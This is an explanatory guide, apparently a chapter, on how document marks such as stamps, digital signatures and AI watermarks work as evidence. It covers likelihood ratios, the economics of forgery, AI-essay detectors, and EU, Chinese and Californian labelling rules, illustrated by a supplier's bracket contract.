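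A forgery copied from a single picture carries only one key's watermark, just as a genuine picture does. Aremu and colleagues show a forgery made with Müller and colleagues' method that matches one key with a p-value of 0.001, while the p-values for the other three keys are between 0.173 and 0.505. Random keys don't protect against this kind of forgery, but Tripwire-WM does. It doubles the generation time, whereas extra keys slow only the checking.

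### Printing, scanning and white pages

The mark in the photograph of the crates has a fair chance of surviving a crop or a screenshot. One image watermark described earlier usually survived heavy cropping, and fact-checkers found SynthID in a screen capture of the pothole video.

Printing and scanning is harder for a watermark to survive because it combines blur, noise, slight rotation and changes in brightness. Some marks are designed to withstand it, such as StegaStamp, one of the rivals in Google's comparison, which was designed to let phones read hidden links from printed photographs. For other marks, tests of one change at a time give an idea of what a scan might do.

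| Change to a marked picture | HiDDeN: bits read correctly | RivaGAN: bits read correctly |
|---|---|---|
| Light JPEG compression | 57 to 59% | 97 to 100% |
| Blur | 78 to 80% | 97 to 100% |
| Random noise | 49 to 54% | 77 to 86% |

These figures, from Dong and colleagues, are for genuine marks in two published schemes. Noise alone reduced HiDDeN to chance, so it would be unlikely to survive a poor scan. RivaGAN is more likely to survive one, but the table doesn't show the effect of all the changes combined.

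Marks in the starting noise did well in Wang and colleagues' tests, where detectors still found two recent ones in 94 to 98 percent of pictures after JPEG compression and in 84 to 99 percent after blurring. Those tests didn't include rotation, and Gowal and colleagues note that the original tests of Gaussian Shading didn't either. They add that a small rotation can disrupt a neural network more than a quarter turn does. This matters for documents because pages rarely lie straight on a scanner.

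The contract is a harder case than the photograph, even before anyone prints it. A pixel watermark is easiest to hide in texture, such as the grain of wooden crates. On blank white paper, the same changes would appear as grey speckles. Gowal and colleagues list black-and-white images, sparse drawings and logos with few colours among the hardest images to mark. A mark in such an image may be visible, or may have to be so faint that it is easily lost. They also say a provider can leave nearly uniform images unmarked.

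A page of black text on white is much like these pictures. Scanning software also often turns pale greys into pure white, which would erase a faint mark in the background. The detector could therefore find nothing in the scanned contract even if an image generator made the whole page, so the buyer learns very little from that result.

A forger might also generate only the red stamp and paste it into an ordinary document. A round stamp 4 centimetres across covers about 2 percent of an A4 page, so a detector that examines the whole page could easily miss the stamp's watermark. The buyer can crop the scan to the stamp and test the crop alone, but it may contain too few pixels for a reliable result.

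If Claude drafted the contract, the watermark in its wording remains after printing and scanning. Someone with access to the detector can test the wording once software has converted the scan back into text.

### Why the mark can't show who agreed

Like the watermark in Claude's wording, a SynthID watermark in the scanned contract would not show who sent it. The watermark may be there because X's clerk asked an AI tool to remove a coffee stain from a genuine scan. In that case, the buyer should compare the cleaned-up page with the original scan, because the tool may have redrawn a figure incorrectly.

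A forger can paste a photographed stamp onto a typed page without using an image generator, so there is no watermark to find.

Even a mark that identified X's account with an AI company would show at most that someone used the account to make or edit the picture. That person might have been an employee preparing a sample contract for a training course. A forger might also have copied the identifier from another of X's pictures.

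The evidence that X agreed is still its digital signature on the PDF and its confirmation by telephone.

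## Working out how much a mark is worth as evidence

The buyer now has a red stamp, a valid signature, a watermarked inspection report and X's word over the telephone. To compare them, the buyer can estimate how often each would appear if the contract were genuine and how often if it were forged.

### Calculating the likelihood ratio

Suppose 5 percent of the contracts that reach such buyers are fraudulent, and a red stamp appears on 99 percent of the genuine contracts and 95 percent of the fraudulent ones. These figures are invented, as are all others in this section without a named source.

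Of 10,000 contracts, 9,500 are genuine, and 9,405 of those have a stamp. The other 500 are fraudulent, and 475 of those have a stamp. So 475 of the 9,880 stamped contracts are fraudulent, and seeing a stamp lowers the chance of fraud only from 5 percent to 4.8 percent. A missing stamp is better evidence. Only 120 contracts lack one, and 25 of them, about 21 percent, are fraudulent.

Suppose 500 of 10,000 contracts are fraudulent, and a digital signature verifies on 98 percent of the genuine contracts and 0.1 percent of the fraudulent ones. On average, the signature will verify on 9,310 genuine contracts and 0.5 fraudulent ones. A valid signature therefore cuts the chance of fraud from 5 percent to about 0.005 percent.

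The general rule uses the likelihood ratio:

LR = P(mark | genuine) / P(mark | fraudulent)

odds after seeing the mark = odds before × LR

The stamp's ratio is 0.99/0.95, or 1.04, and the signature's is 0.98/0.001, or 980. Before looking at either mark, the buyer puts the odds that the contract is genuine at 19 to 1. The stamp raises those odds to 19.8 to 1, while the signature alone would raise them to 18,620 to 1.

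Forensic scientists use the same ratio in reports for courts. The European network of forensic institutes (ENFSI) has a guideline for evaluative reporting (2015) that includes a scale for describing the ratio in words. A ratio of 1 means the evidence gives no assistance, 2 to 10 is weak support, and 100 to 1,000 is moderately strong support. The stamp's ratio is below the weak band, and the signature's is near the top of the moderately strong band.

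ENFSI also suggests trying other probabilities when the true ones are uncertain. If 1 percent of fraudulent contracts had a valid signature, ten times the assumed rate, the chance that a contract with a valid signature was fraudulent would still be only 0.05 percent.

The strength of a missing signature as evidence depends much more on the assumptions than that of a valid one. If 98 percent of genuine sellers sign digitally, an unsigned contract has a 72 percent chance of being fraudulent. If only 30 percent do, the chance is 7 percent, hardly higher than before the buyer checked for a signature. Even then, a valid signature would be 300 times as likely on a genuine contract as on a fraudulent one.

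### Choosing the right alternative

A likelihood ratio compares two explanations and has no bearing on any others, so one mark can have several ratios.

| Evidence | Explanations compared | How often it appears under each | Ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| Red stamp | X issued the contract, or an outsider forged it | 99%, 95% | 1.04 |
| Valid signature | X issued the contract, or an outsider forged it | 98%, 0.1% | 980 |
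| Valid signature | An authorised employee signed, or an unauthorised one used X's key | 98%, 98% | 1 |
| Veo logo on a video from X | AI made the video, or X filmed it | 50%, 0.1% | 500 |
| Veo logo on a video from X's competitor | AI made the video, or X filmed it | 50%, 50% | 1 |
| Watermark in a 200-token text | The AI model worked on the text, or the match is chance | 85%, 1% | 85 |
| Watermark in a 200-token text | The AI model worked on the text, or a skilled forger imitated the mark | 85%, 50% | 1.7 |
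| Watermark in a photograph | AI worked on the picture, or the match is chance | 90%, 0.1% | 900 |
| Watermark in a photograph | AI invented the crates, or AI retouched a picture of real ones | 90%, 90% | 1 |

The 85 percent and 1 percent figures come from the earlier worked example of Aaronson's scheme. The 50 percent figure for a skilled forger is within the range researchers measured against other text watermarks.

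The buyer can multiply the ratios of several pieces of evidence only if the pieces are independent. A forger who has made a letterhead with an image generator can make a business card, an old invoice and a licence in a few minutes, so the four together are only slightly stronger evidence than one alone. If each has a ratio of 2, their combined ratio is a little above 2, rather than the 16 that multiplying would give. A telephone call to a number the buyer found independently adds much more, because a forger would need a different kind of access to fake the answer.

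### When forgery pays

The 95 percent and the 0.1 percent are not fixed properties of the marks. They depend on how many forgers find each mark worth faking. Forgery pays when

qG > c + dF

Here q is the chance that the victim accepts the document, G is the gain, c is the cost of making the mark, d is the chance of punishment and F is the punishment measured in money. Suppose the deposit on the brackets is 12,000 euros.

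| | Known salesperson forges a stamp | Anonymous stranger forges a stamp | Anonymous stranger forges a signature |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expected gain, qG | 0.3 × 12,000 = 3,600 | 0.3 × 12,000 = 3,600 | 0.9 × 12,000 = 10,800 |
| Cost of the mark, c | 20 | 20 | 20,000 |
| Expected punishment, dF | 0.3 × 50,000 = 15,000 | 0.001 × 50,000 = 50 | 0.001 × 50,000 = 50 |
| Does forgery pay? | No | Yes | No |

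A stamp relies almost entirely on dF, so it deters the salesperson but not the stranger. A signature relies on c and works against both, as long as the salesperson doesn't have access to the key.

The last column has a higher q because buyers trust signatures more than stamps. The signature's protection is also limited, because at these figures stealing X's key would be profitable once the deposit exceeded about 22,300 euros.

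A watermark that a forger can learn from samples has a different kind of cost. The forger pays once to learn the pattern and then very little for each forged text:

c = K/n + m

If learning a watermark's pattern costs K and producing each forgery costs m, then n forgeries cost K/n + m each. Suppose K is 5,000 euros, mostly for a specialist's time, and m is 10 cents. A single forgery then costs about 5,000 euros, but each of 1,000 forgeries costs 5.10 euros, and each of 100,000 costs 15 cents. Learning the pattern to fake one letter about X's brackets would be extravagant, but a propaganda operation could easily afford it. If someone publishes a working tool, the next forger may not have to pay K.

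A stolen signing key also has a one-off cost, but X can have the certificate revoked, which limits n if buyers' software checks for revocations. An AI company can change its watermark key so that forgers have to start again, but it must keep testing for the old key or it will no longer recognise its older texts.

Wang and colleagues argue that detecting attempted forgeries is as important to an AI company as rejecting them, because a forged AI mark can harm the company. In the formula, rejecting forgeries lowers q, and detecting them could also raise d, but only if the company can identify the forger.

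### Why the chance of acceptance changes

The formula treats q as fixed, but people check more carefully when more is at stake. *The Economics of Counterfeiting* (Quercioli and Smith, 2015) includes this effect in a model of fake banknotes. In the model, forgers enter the business until the expected revenue from passing notes equals the production cost plus the expected punishment. This is the same formula with an equals sign, except that q depends on how carefully the public checks and how good the fakes are.

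The model predicts that fakes are rare among the smallest notes, which aren't worth faking, and among the largest, which people examine too closely. The evidence partly fits. Americans found about 2 fakes per million one-dollar notes in circulation and 72 per million twenties. The rate for hundreds was higher, at 81, but the rate for the 500-euro note was less than a tenth of the rate for the 200-euro note.

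If contracts follow the same pattern, a 40,000-euro order is at risk because it is large enough to interest a forger but too small for the buyer to send a lawyer to inspect the seal. The comparison has limits, because someone who accepts a fake banknote can unwittingly pass it on, while the bracket buyer bears the loss.

Quercioli and Smith also find that heavier penalties reduce counterfeiting but make people check less. A long prison sentence for forging seals may therefore make buyers less careful about checking them, even when the forger is beyond the reach of the law.

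The history of dollar counterfeiting resembles what AI has done to business documents. Excluding fakes of Colombian origin, the share of counterfeit $20 bills made with scanners and printers rose from 14 percent in 1995 to 98.5 percent in 2004. Police once seized about 90 percent of counterfeit money before it circulated, but by the 2000s about 80 percent reached circulation. Canada had more success in the 1970s, when it introduced multicoloured notes that were hard to print and easy to check. The rate of fakes in circulation fell by 93 to 99 percent, though only temporarily.

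### Cheap to make, expensive to fake

A good mark doesn't have to burden its honest user. In *A general signalling theory*, Számadó, Zachar and Penn (2026) argue that signals stay honest when deceivers lose more than they gain by deceiving, even if honest signallers lose nothing. They reject biologists' long-standing explanation that honest animal signals, such as the peacock's train, are reliable because they burden the signaller.

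Digital signatures fit this account well because X can sign the contract in a fraction of a second, while an outsider has to steal X's key. Embossed paper and gold foil are harder for X than for a forger, since they cost X money on every contract and a forger can photograph them.

When a signal becomes easy to fake, it can lose much of its value even for people who use it honestly. Cui, Dias and Ye studied this on Freelancer.com, a marketplace for online work, in *Signaling in the Age of AI* (2025). A cover letter tailored to the job used to suggest that the applicant had made an effort. In April 2023 the site gave some members a tool that wrote tailored letters with one click. The correlation between tailoring and getting a reply from the employer then fell by 52 percent, including for letters written without the tool. The correlation between replies and the applicant's reputation score,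 which reflects past work on the site, rose by 22 percent.

GPT-4 had come out a month before the tool, so the tool may not explain the whole drop. Cui and colleagues also found no change in total hiring or wages. But employers may still end up hiring less able workers. In *Making Talk Cheap*, Galdin and Silbert (2025) used data from the same site to simulate hiring if written applications no longer revealed anything about ability. In the simulation, employers hired the most able fifth of workers 19 percent less often and the least able fifth 14 percent more often.

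Buyers who used to trust a long, well-written correspondence should make the same adjustment as these employers and give more weight to a supplier's record of completed orders.

### Comparing the marks

| Mark | To forge | To transplant | To remove | To check | Who can check |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ink stamp or a picture of one | A few euros, plus the risk of punishment | Minutes in an image editor | Minutes, but few people want to | A telephone call | Anyone who can reach the company |
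| Visible AI logo | Minutes | Minutes | Seconds | A glance, or hours to trace the original | Anyone |
| Digital signature on a PDF | Stealing a key or deceiving its holder | Infeasible onto a different text; free with the whole file | Seconds, by printing or a screenshot | Seconds | Anyone with a PDF reader |
| Signed printed code | As for a signature | A photocopy, which fails if the reader compares the details | Seconds, by cutting it off | A scan and a careful comparison | Anyone with the app |
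| Content Credential | A stolen key or a flawed camera | Infeasible onto a different picture if the checker tests the hash | Seconds, by a screenshot | Seconds | Anyone |
| Text watermark | A one-off cost to learn the pattern | Nothing, to change a few words under it | A paraphrase | Little, for whoever holds the key | The AI company and those it admits |
| Image watermark | From one marked picture, for some schemes | The same | From easy to difficult, depending on the scheme | An upload | Anyone, for some schemes |

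*On the Difficulty of Constructing a Robust and Publicly-Detectable Watermark* (2025) lists three properties of an ideal mark: nobody could forge it without the key, it would survive ordinary handling, and anyone could check it. Signed metadata doesn't survive ordinary handling, and not everyone can currently check text watermarks.

Public checking is further along for images than for text. Simons (2026), in *Anthropic reveals how Claude secretly watermarks AI-written text*, reports that OpenAI has also adopted Google's SynthID for images. The last column may change further, since *PP-Mark* (2026) proposes a watermark that anyone could verify and that resists copying from a single picture.

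### A supplier's contract

For the bracket contract, the cost of forging the mark decides how much it is worth as evidence. A stranger can fake the stamp for 20 euros, and a buyer who sees it still faces a 4.8 percent chance of fraud. Forging the signature would cost far more than the deposit is worth.

If X couldn't sign digitally, a telephone call would do nearly as well. Suppose a call would produce a confirmation for 95 percent of genuine contracts and 1 percent of forged ones. A confirmation would then be 95 times as likely for a genuine contract as for a forged one, and would reduce the chance of fraud from 4.8 percent to about 0.05 percent. The call would take the buyer ten minutes.

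After either check, forgery is no longer the main danger. If 1 in 100 genuine sellers takes deposits for goods it doesn't have, that risk is about 200 times as large as the risk of forgery that remains after a valid signature. Studying the signature further would waste the buyer's time, which would be better spent finding out whether the seller has the brackets.

### A leaked memo

Suppose a journalist receives a leaked memo in which X's director tells staff that the warehouse holds only 5,000 brackets. X replies that AI wrote the memo, and a laboratory with access to the detector finds Claude's watermark in it.

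Directors also use Claude to write real memos, so X could be right that an AI wrote this one even if the memo is genuine. If the watermark appears in 30 percent of X's genuine memos and 60 percent of fabricated ones, finding it doubles the odds of fabrication. A journalist who had thought both explanations equally likely would now put the chance of fabrication at 67 percent, which is far too low to dismiss the story.

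A genuine AI mark is weak evidence that the memo is fake, because X could have Claude rephrase a genuine memo for a few cents and publish the marked result as the version that leaked. The journalist should therefore test the copy that came from the source. Even if that copy is marked, an honest source may have used Claude to hide who wrote down the memo's contents.

A hoax in January 2026 shows what a watermark can contribute. Platformer's *Debunking the AI food delivery hoax that fooled Reddit* describes an anonymous Reddit user who claimed to be an engineer at a food delivery company. He wrote that the company gave its drivers a "desperation score" and withheld better-paid orders from the most desperate. The post received 86,000 upvotes. He then sent the reporter Casey Newton a photograph of an Uber Eats employee badge and an 18-page technical report with the word "Confidential" on every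 page.

The report fooled Newton at first. He writes that for most of his career, such a document would have seemed credible largely because it would have taken so long to make. AI can now produce one in minutes.

Newton uploaded the badge to Gemini, which detected a SynthID watermark and reported that Google's AI had edited or generated most or all of the image. This was good evidence that the badge was fake, but an honest employee might also have used a Google tool to blur out his name, as the source had offered to do. The source's other responses were harder to explain innocently. When Newton asked for colleagues who could discuss the report, he replied, "Not really." When Newton asked for his name and LinkedIn profile, he said goodbye and later deleted his account on the messaging app.

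Jones (2026) reports in *AI-generated Reddit post shows challenges in detecting fact from fiction* that some news outlets had made the story seem more credible before several journalists exposed the evidence as AI-made. A journalist with X's memo should likewise look for a second employee who has seen it, because inventing a colleague who can answer questions about the warehouse takes much more work than inventing a memo.

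### A student essay

A student's essay tests positive for Claude's watermark, and the university allows AI for translation and polishing but not for writing. Suppose that of 1,000 essays, Claude wrote 100, polished 300 within the rules and had no part in the other 600. Suppose also that the detector finds the mark in 85 percent of the essays Claude wrote, half of those it polished and 1 percent of the rest. Then 241 essays would test positive, and 85 of them, or 35 percent, would come from students who broke the rules.

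The students who cheated also have the best reason to remove the mark. If they all paraphrase their essays and 70 percent escape detection, only 30 of them test positive, along with 150 students who used Claude as the rules allow and 6 who didn't use it. The share of cheats among the accused falls to 16 percent. Because the mark is easy to remove, most of the students who test positive are ones who saw no need to hide their use of Claude.

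Permitted and forbidden uses of AI are hard to separate because AI is so common. *Does 'AI‑watermarking' mean the party is over for cheating students?* (Bassett, 2026) cites a British survey in which 94 percent of undergraduates used AI in their assessments.

When a detector works without a key, its false positive rate depends on how the student writes. *Who Wrote This?* (2026) describes a 2023 test in which seven detectors wrongly flagged, on average, 61.3 percent of 91 English essays by non-native speakers. Even if a detector with that error rate caught every AI essay, it would be only 1.6 times as likely to flag an AI essay as one these students wrote themselves.

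Some current detectors do much better. *AI-written admissions essays are widespread but penalized* (2026) found very low false positive rates for GPTZero and Pangram on essays written before ChatGPT, although the rates were much higher when the researchers also counted "mixed" verdicts as false positives. *Style as a Confound* (2026) tested various detectors on the same human-written academic texts and found false positive rates from under 1 percent to nearly 100 percent. A score can't be interpreted without knowing the detector's error rate on similar writers.

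Garland (2026) argues in *AI Detectors Fail Diverse Student Populations* that better engineering can't eliminate false accusations. Some students naturally write like an AI model, and an examiner who sees one essay doesn't know how that student usually writes, so any useful detector that judges only the text will falsely accuse some of them. A keyed watermark largely avoids this problem because it doesn't depend on style. But it can't show whether the student was allowed to use AI, so Garland's advice never to treat a score as sole evidence of misconduct applies to watermarks too.

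To evade detection, students can pay a few dollars for a report from the same detection program their university uses, then edit the essay until the score drops, according to Times Higher Education's *Universities must help shut down the illicit AI detection economy*. They can't do this with Claude's watermark while access to its detector remains restricted.

Bassett recommends assessments where the university can verify who is doing the work, such as oral presentations and supervised tasks. Answering questions about the essay for ten minutes takes an honest student very little effort, while a student who had Claude write it would have to learn the subject first.

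## Choosing marks for documents you issue

Company X has spent a week answering questions about one contract and wants the next buyer to have fewer. It should first decide which claim its marks have to support, and then who has to check them. It can then choose the marks, protect the key or seal used to make them, and give recipients a way to confirm a document.

### Choosing the claim and the reader

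Buyers care that a contract contains the exact terms X issued, and that the brackets look the way they do in the brochure photograph. Few care whether an AI model helped with the wording, so X has little reason to pay for a mark that shows whether one did.

X then has to consider what the recipient can check. A European purchasing manager has a PDF reader, a guard at the warehouse gate has a phone and a sheet of paper, and a Chinese bank clerk expects a red seal. None of them is likely to have access to a text watermark detector.

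| Claim | Who checks | Suitable mark |
|---|---|---|
| X issued this file and nobody has changed it | A buyer with a PDF reader | Digital signature |
| X issued this sheet of paper | A guard with a phone | Signed printed code |
| X formally agreed, by Chinese custom | A Chinese bank, court or customer | Company seal and the legal representative's signature |
| AI made or changed this picture | Anyone who sees it | Visible label, with any signed metadata left in place |
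| The offer is still open | Anyone who has the contract | None: the recipient has to ask X |

The case in the last row needs a different solution because a signature on an old offer remains valid after X raises its price. X can limit the problem by putting an expiry date in the signed text.

Before using a mark, X should send a sample to someone outside the company. If X's certificate comes from an authority that the buyer's software doesn't trust, the software will show a warning on every genuine contract. Buyers who learn to ignore that warning will also ignore it on a forgery.

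### What EU law requires of the AI company

Article 50 of the EU's AI Act, in force since August 2, 2026, sets different duties for providers and deployers. A provider supplies an AI system under its own name, as Anthropic does with Claude. A deployer uses one in its work, as X does when it has Claude draft a contract. The Act also covers companies outside the EU if the output of their AI system is used there, so X has to consider it when writing to a European buyer.

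The provider must ensure that its system's output is "marked in a machine-readable format and detectable as artificially generated or manipulated". Article 50 doesn't prescribe a technique. The details are in Bontcheva, Bechmann and colleagues' *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*, which the EU published on June 10, 2026. The official PDF is on the European Commission's web page about the Code.

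| What the AI system produces | Signed metadata | Hidden watermark |
|---|---|---|
| Images, audio and video | Yes | Yes |
| Text in a PDF, Word or HTML file | Yes | Yes, unless it is under 200 tokens |
| Free-form text of more than 200 tokens, such as a chat answer | No, it can't carry any | Yes |
| Free-form text under 200 tokens | No | No |

The finished contract should carry both marks if X downloads it from an AI tool as a PDF, but only the watermark remains if X's sales manager copies the text from a chat window into Word.

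Signing the Code is voluntary, but a company that doesn't sign must show in some other way that it complies with the Act. Signing makes compliance easier to show, although under the Code, adherence isn't conclusive evidence of it. According to Morais Leitão's *Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026), the Commission found the Code adequate on July 8, and the European AI Board agreed the next day. The European Commission (2026) counted 266 signatories by November 18, including Anthropic, Google, Meta, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI.

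The European Commission's (2026) guidelines on Article 50 exempt source code, spelling and grammar corrections, and AI translations, among other things, from the duty to mark. Summaries, and paraphrases that change the style and meaning, do need a mark. EU law therefore doesn't require a mark on a contract that X's manager wrote in German and had Claude translate. The translation may still contain Claude's watermark, so a watermark doesn't prove that the law treats a text as AI-generated.

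There is also a narrow exemption for business use. It covers strictly technical output that only a limited group inside the companies concerned will see, with safeguards to keep it there. A production plan might qualify, but a contract that X sends to a buyer doesn't.

Providers that follow the Code must also offer a free detector. Those with fewer than a million monthly users may charge people who make very large numbers of requests, if the detector is expensive to run. If the public may see the content, they must also have access to the detector, except for watermarks in free-form text. Those watermarks are less reliable, so until better methods exist, a provider may limit access to verified experts, such as regulators, fact-checkers and researchers. That is why the buyer of the brackets needed a university to test the inspection report.

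Someone who doesn't know which model produced a picture may have to try several companies' detectors. Signatories have until February 2, 2027 to make this easier. They can agree on a common way to query each other's detectors, build a shared detector, or embed a publicly readable mark that shows which detector to use.

Bontcheva and colleagues also require providers to supply a digitally signed copy of a detection result on request. The signed copy contains a hash of the tested content, an identifier for the detector and the time of the test. If the buyer later sues over the inspection report, a court can check that the result is genuine and belongs to that exact text. The buyer must keep an exact copy of the text the university submitted, because the provider must delete its own after the test.

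The Code sets no maximum false positive rate. Signatories must measure their error rates on varied content and test their marks against ordinary processing, such as printing and scanning, and against deliberate copying and removal. They can use their own benchmarks until recognised ones exist. A signed result proves what the detector reported, but a court would still have to ask how often that detector is wrong.

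### What EU law requires of the issuer

As a deployer, X has to add a visible label in two situations. The first is when it uses AI to make or alter a deep fake, which the Act defines as a picture, video or recording that resembles existing people, objects, places, entities or events and would falsely appear authentic. The European Commission interprets "existing" broadly to include anything that could plausibly exist. An AI picture of a warehouse full of X's brackets would qualify even if no such warehouse exists. The rule applies whether or not the picture is published, so it would cover one that X emails to a single buyer.

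A photograph of real brackets against an AI-generated background usually needs no label, as long as it doesn't mislead buyers about the product. An AI picture that makes the brackets look better than they are needs a label people can see without special tools, so X can't rely on the AI company's hidden mark.

The second situation is when X publishes AI-generated text to inform the public on a matter of public interest. This rule doesn't cover the bracket contract, because the Commission doesn't count professional correspondence as published. It doesn't cover ordinary product descriptions either, unless they make claims about matters such as health, consumer safety or sustainability. It could cover a sustainability report on X's website.

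X doesn't have to label such a report if a person has reviewed it or an editor has had control over it, and a named person or company takes editorial responsibility for publishing it. The reviewer must know the subject and at least check the facts, not just correct the spelling. The exception no longer applies if somebody has Claude rewrite a section after the reviewer approves the report. X also has to publish contact details for whoever is responsible.

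| | AI company's hidden mark | X's visible label |
|---|---|---|
| Contract that Claude drafted | Required | Not required |
| Contract that Claude only translated | Not required | Not required |
| Public sustainability report by Claude, unreviewed | Required | Required |
| The same report after a proper human review | Required | Not required |
| Realistic AI picture of a full warehouse | Required | Required, even after a human review |

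The EU provides a free icon with the letters "AI" to use as the visible label. One version adds the word "generated", another adds "modified", and a third leaves room for the issuer's own explanation. In user tests for the Code, people noticed and understood the icons better when they included a written explanation. Companies may use an equivalent label if it follows the same design rules. The Code suggests putting the label in the top right corner of pictures and near the headline of text. In a video, the label should appear at the start and, where possible, at regular intervals, so people who join late or see only a clip don't miss it.

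Anyone can download the icon and put it on a genuine photograph, so it is as easy to forge as the Veo logo.

Breaking Article 50 can bring a fine of up to 15 million euros or 3 percent of worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher. For small and medium-sized companies, the limit is the lower of the two. If X is one of these and has a turnover of 10 million euros, its maximum fine would be 300,000 euros.

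AI systems that were on the market before August 2 had until December 2, 2026 to start marking their output. Nobody has to mark older output. But if someone generated an article in July and publishes it now, the labelling rule for text applies.

### Forging and removing marks in the EU, China and California

Article 50 requires AI companies and their customers to add marks and labels. It doesn't forbid outsiders from forging them, though a forger can still face prosecution under ordinary fraud and forgery laws. It also doesn't directly forbid removing them, but signatories of the Code must prohibit their users from intentionally removing or tampering with marks in metadata. That clause doesn't mention watermarks, so it doesn't clearly cover paraphrasing a text to remove its watermark. Signatories also must not sell or promote tools for getting around the marks.

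China's Measures for Labeling AI-Generated Synthetic Content took effect on September 1, 2025. Article 10 prohibits maliciously deleting, altering, forging or hiding the labels that the Measures require, or providing tools or services for doing so. It also prohibits using improper labels to harm someone's lawful rights. That seems to cover a reversal attack, such as a competitor putting an AI label on a company's genuine contract to discredit it.

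The Chinese rules also affect how X drafts its contracts. Chatbots and writing tools in China must put a visible notice in the text they generate, including in exported files, and a label in the file's metadata that identifies the provider. The Measures encourage watermarks but don't require them. If X doesn't want "AI-generated" printed on its contract, Article 9 lets it ask the provider for a version without the visible label, but X shouldn't delete the notice itself. The provider must first make clear that X is responsible for any labelling, and then keep a record of the request for at least six months.

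California's AI Transparency Act applies only to AI systems with more than a million monthly users, and only to images, video and audio. Under a 2025 amendment, the act's duties for AI companies start on August 2, 2026. Those companies must give users the option of a visible label, put a hidden label in the content and provide a free detector. The penalty is $5,000 per violation, and each day counts as a separate violation.

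| | EU | China | California |
|---|---|---|---|
| Does it cover text? | Yes | Yes | No |
| Does it forbid forging a mark? | Not in Article 50 | Yes, if malicious | No |
| Does it forbid removing one? | Through signatories' terms of use, for metadata | Yes, if malicious | Only for certain companies |

In California, companies that license an AI system from its provider must keep the system's ability to add the labels, and the provider must revoke the licence if it learns that they have removed it. From 2027, large online platforms may not knowingly strip provenance data from content that people upload. These rules don't cover a private person who crops out a label or adds a false one.

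Of the three sets of rules, only China's makes forging an AI mark an offence in itself. Even that rule does little against a forger nobody can find, so legal protection isn't a good reason for X to choose a weak mark.

### Protecting the key and the seal

A digital signature is reliable evidence that X issued a contract only if X controls who uses its private key. Keeping the key on a device that is locked away protects it from thieves, but not from misuse by an employee who is allowed to use it. X can reduce that risk by having one person prepare the contract and another read the final file before approving and signing it.

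X should also use separate keys for separate purposes, for example one for contracts and another for marketing photographs. If someone steals the marketing key, X can then revoke that key's certificate without casting doubt on its contracts.

Someone at X needs to know in advance how to reach the certificate authority at night or on a holiday to revoke a stolen key, so that a thief has as little time as possible to use it. An independent time stamp on each signature lets X show later which contracts it signed before the theft.

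The ink seal also needs to be kept by someone other than the person who asks for it. Each entry in X's seal register should include the contract number, because an entry such as "one sales contract" is too vague to check later.

Many companies remove all metadata from documents before sending them, to avoid revealing employees' names or old comments. If the file came from an AI tool, this may also remove the AI company's signed mark and break the company's terms of use. Deleting only the names and comments is safer. The Code encourages AI companies to store personal details separately from the AI mark, which should make this easier.

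X should do all of this before it signs, or the signature may fail.

### Letting recipients confirm a document

Instead of relying on a mark, a recipient can ask the issuer. X can answer by telephone or run an online register of the documents it has issued. A register could work like this:

1. X gives each contract a random code and records the code, the date, a hash of the file and whether the contract is still in force.
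2. The buyer finds X's website independently and enters the code.
3. The buyer's browser computes the hash of the received file and compares it with the one in the register.
4. The register reports that the file matches, that it differs, that X has replaced or withdrawn the contract, or that no such contract exists.

The buyer can check the register to see whether an offer is still open, which a signature can't show. Issuers without a signing certificate can use a register too. But the file has to be identical to the registered one, so a scan of the paper contract would fail. X could instead have the register display the price and quantity, so the buyer could compare them with a printout, but anyone who saw the code could also read them.

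Even a register that contains only hashes can reveal private information. A competitor who knows X's standard contract, the buyer and the quantity, but not the price, can fill in every price from 1.00 to 9.99 euros, compute the 900 hashes and see which one is in the register. X can prevent this by putting a long random number in each contract before hashing it. The codes also have to be long. If X has issued 10,000 contracts with six-digit codes, one guess in a hundred will find a real one. Codes of 20 random letters and digits are practically impossible to guess.

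The register also records who looked up which contract and when, unless X deletes those records. Telephone checks have a similar privacy problem, so X's staff should ask the caller for the contract number and terms and say whether they are right, instead of reading the contract out.

The register needs upkeep for as long as people may disagree about a contract, which can be years after delivery. If X lets its web address expire, a fraudster can buy it and run a register that confirms forgeries. If X goes bankrupt, the register may disappear just when buyers need it. AI companies that follow the Code must make sure that a new detector recognises content marked for the old one, and if they shut a detector down without a replacement, they must hand it over to the authorities. No such rule protects buyers who rely on X's register.

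The buyer also depends on X's honesty. X could delete a contract it regrets and claim it never existed. A digital signature is better here, because the buyer keeps the evidence and can check it without X's help.

An outside time stamp can give X's register some of the same strength. Each month, X's software hashes the entries in pairs, then hashes the results in pairs, until a single hash is left. An independent service signs and dates that hash. If X issues 170 contracts in a month, each buyer needs only eight other hashes to recalculate the final one from their own contract. A buyer who keeps those eight hashes and the time-stamped result can prove that the contract was in the register, even if X deletes it later, but not that anyone with authority approved the contract.

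AI companies can keep a register too, by logging everything their models write. Comparing the inspection report with such a log would reveal the altered number of crates, but keeping the log would greatly reduce users' privacy. Freshfields, a law firm, notes that the first draft of the Code required logging or fingerprinting "where necessary", while the final version makes both optional.

A signatory that does log must record only the output, let users control what it stores and for how long, and delete the data once it has served its purpose. Bontcheva and colleagues add that logging or fingerprinting alone doesn't satisfy the Act. Buyers therefore can't count on an AI company having a copy of a disputed text.

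X can keep its own log with far less intrusion because the documents are its own. If it saves the AI draft, the final version and the reviewer's name, it can answer questions about AI use more precisely than any detector. The Code doesn't require records of individual reviews, but a record would help X if a regulator asked whether somebody had read its sustainability report.

### A choice for the bracket contract

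Suppose X issues 2,000 contracts a year. The certificates and devices for signing them cost 1,000 euros a year, or 50 cents per contract. A confirmation call takes ten minutes of an employee's time and costs 5 euros. A register costs 6,000 euros a year to run. These figures are invented, but X can replace them with its own.

If one in five buyers calls, X answers 400 calls a year at a total cost of 2,000 euros. A register that replaced every call would pay for itself only above 1,200 calls. X should therefore sign its contracts and answer the telephone, and reconsider a register if many more buyers start to call. A university that issues thousands of diplomas, which employers may want to check decades later, could easily find a register worthwhile.

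For the contract itself, X can proceed as follows:

1. The sales manager has Claude draft the contract, then checks every term. Because a contract is private correspondence, EU law doesn't require X to label it. X leaves the watermark alone and tells the buyer about the AI draft if asked.
2. X puts the buyer's name, the contract number, its bank details and an expiry date in the text.
3. It adds the red seal for readers who expect one. The seal goes on before the digital signature, so that the signature covers the whole page.
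4. The legal representative reads the final PDF and signs it digitally, with a time stamp. X adds its company signature if the buyer wants one. For a buyer in the EU, that could be a qualified seal, if X can find a recognised provider willing to verify a Chinese company.
5. X records the contract number, the hash and the signatory, and emails the original PDF instead of a scan or a screenshot.
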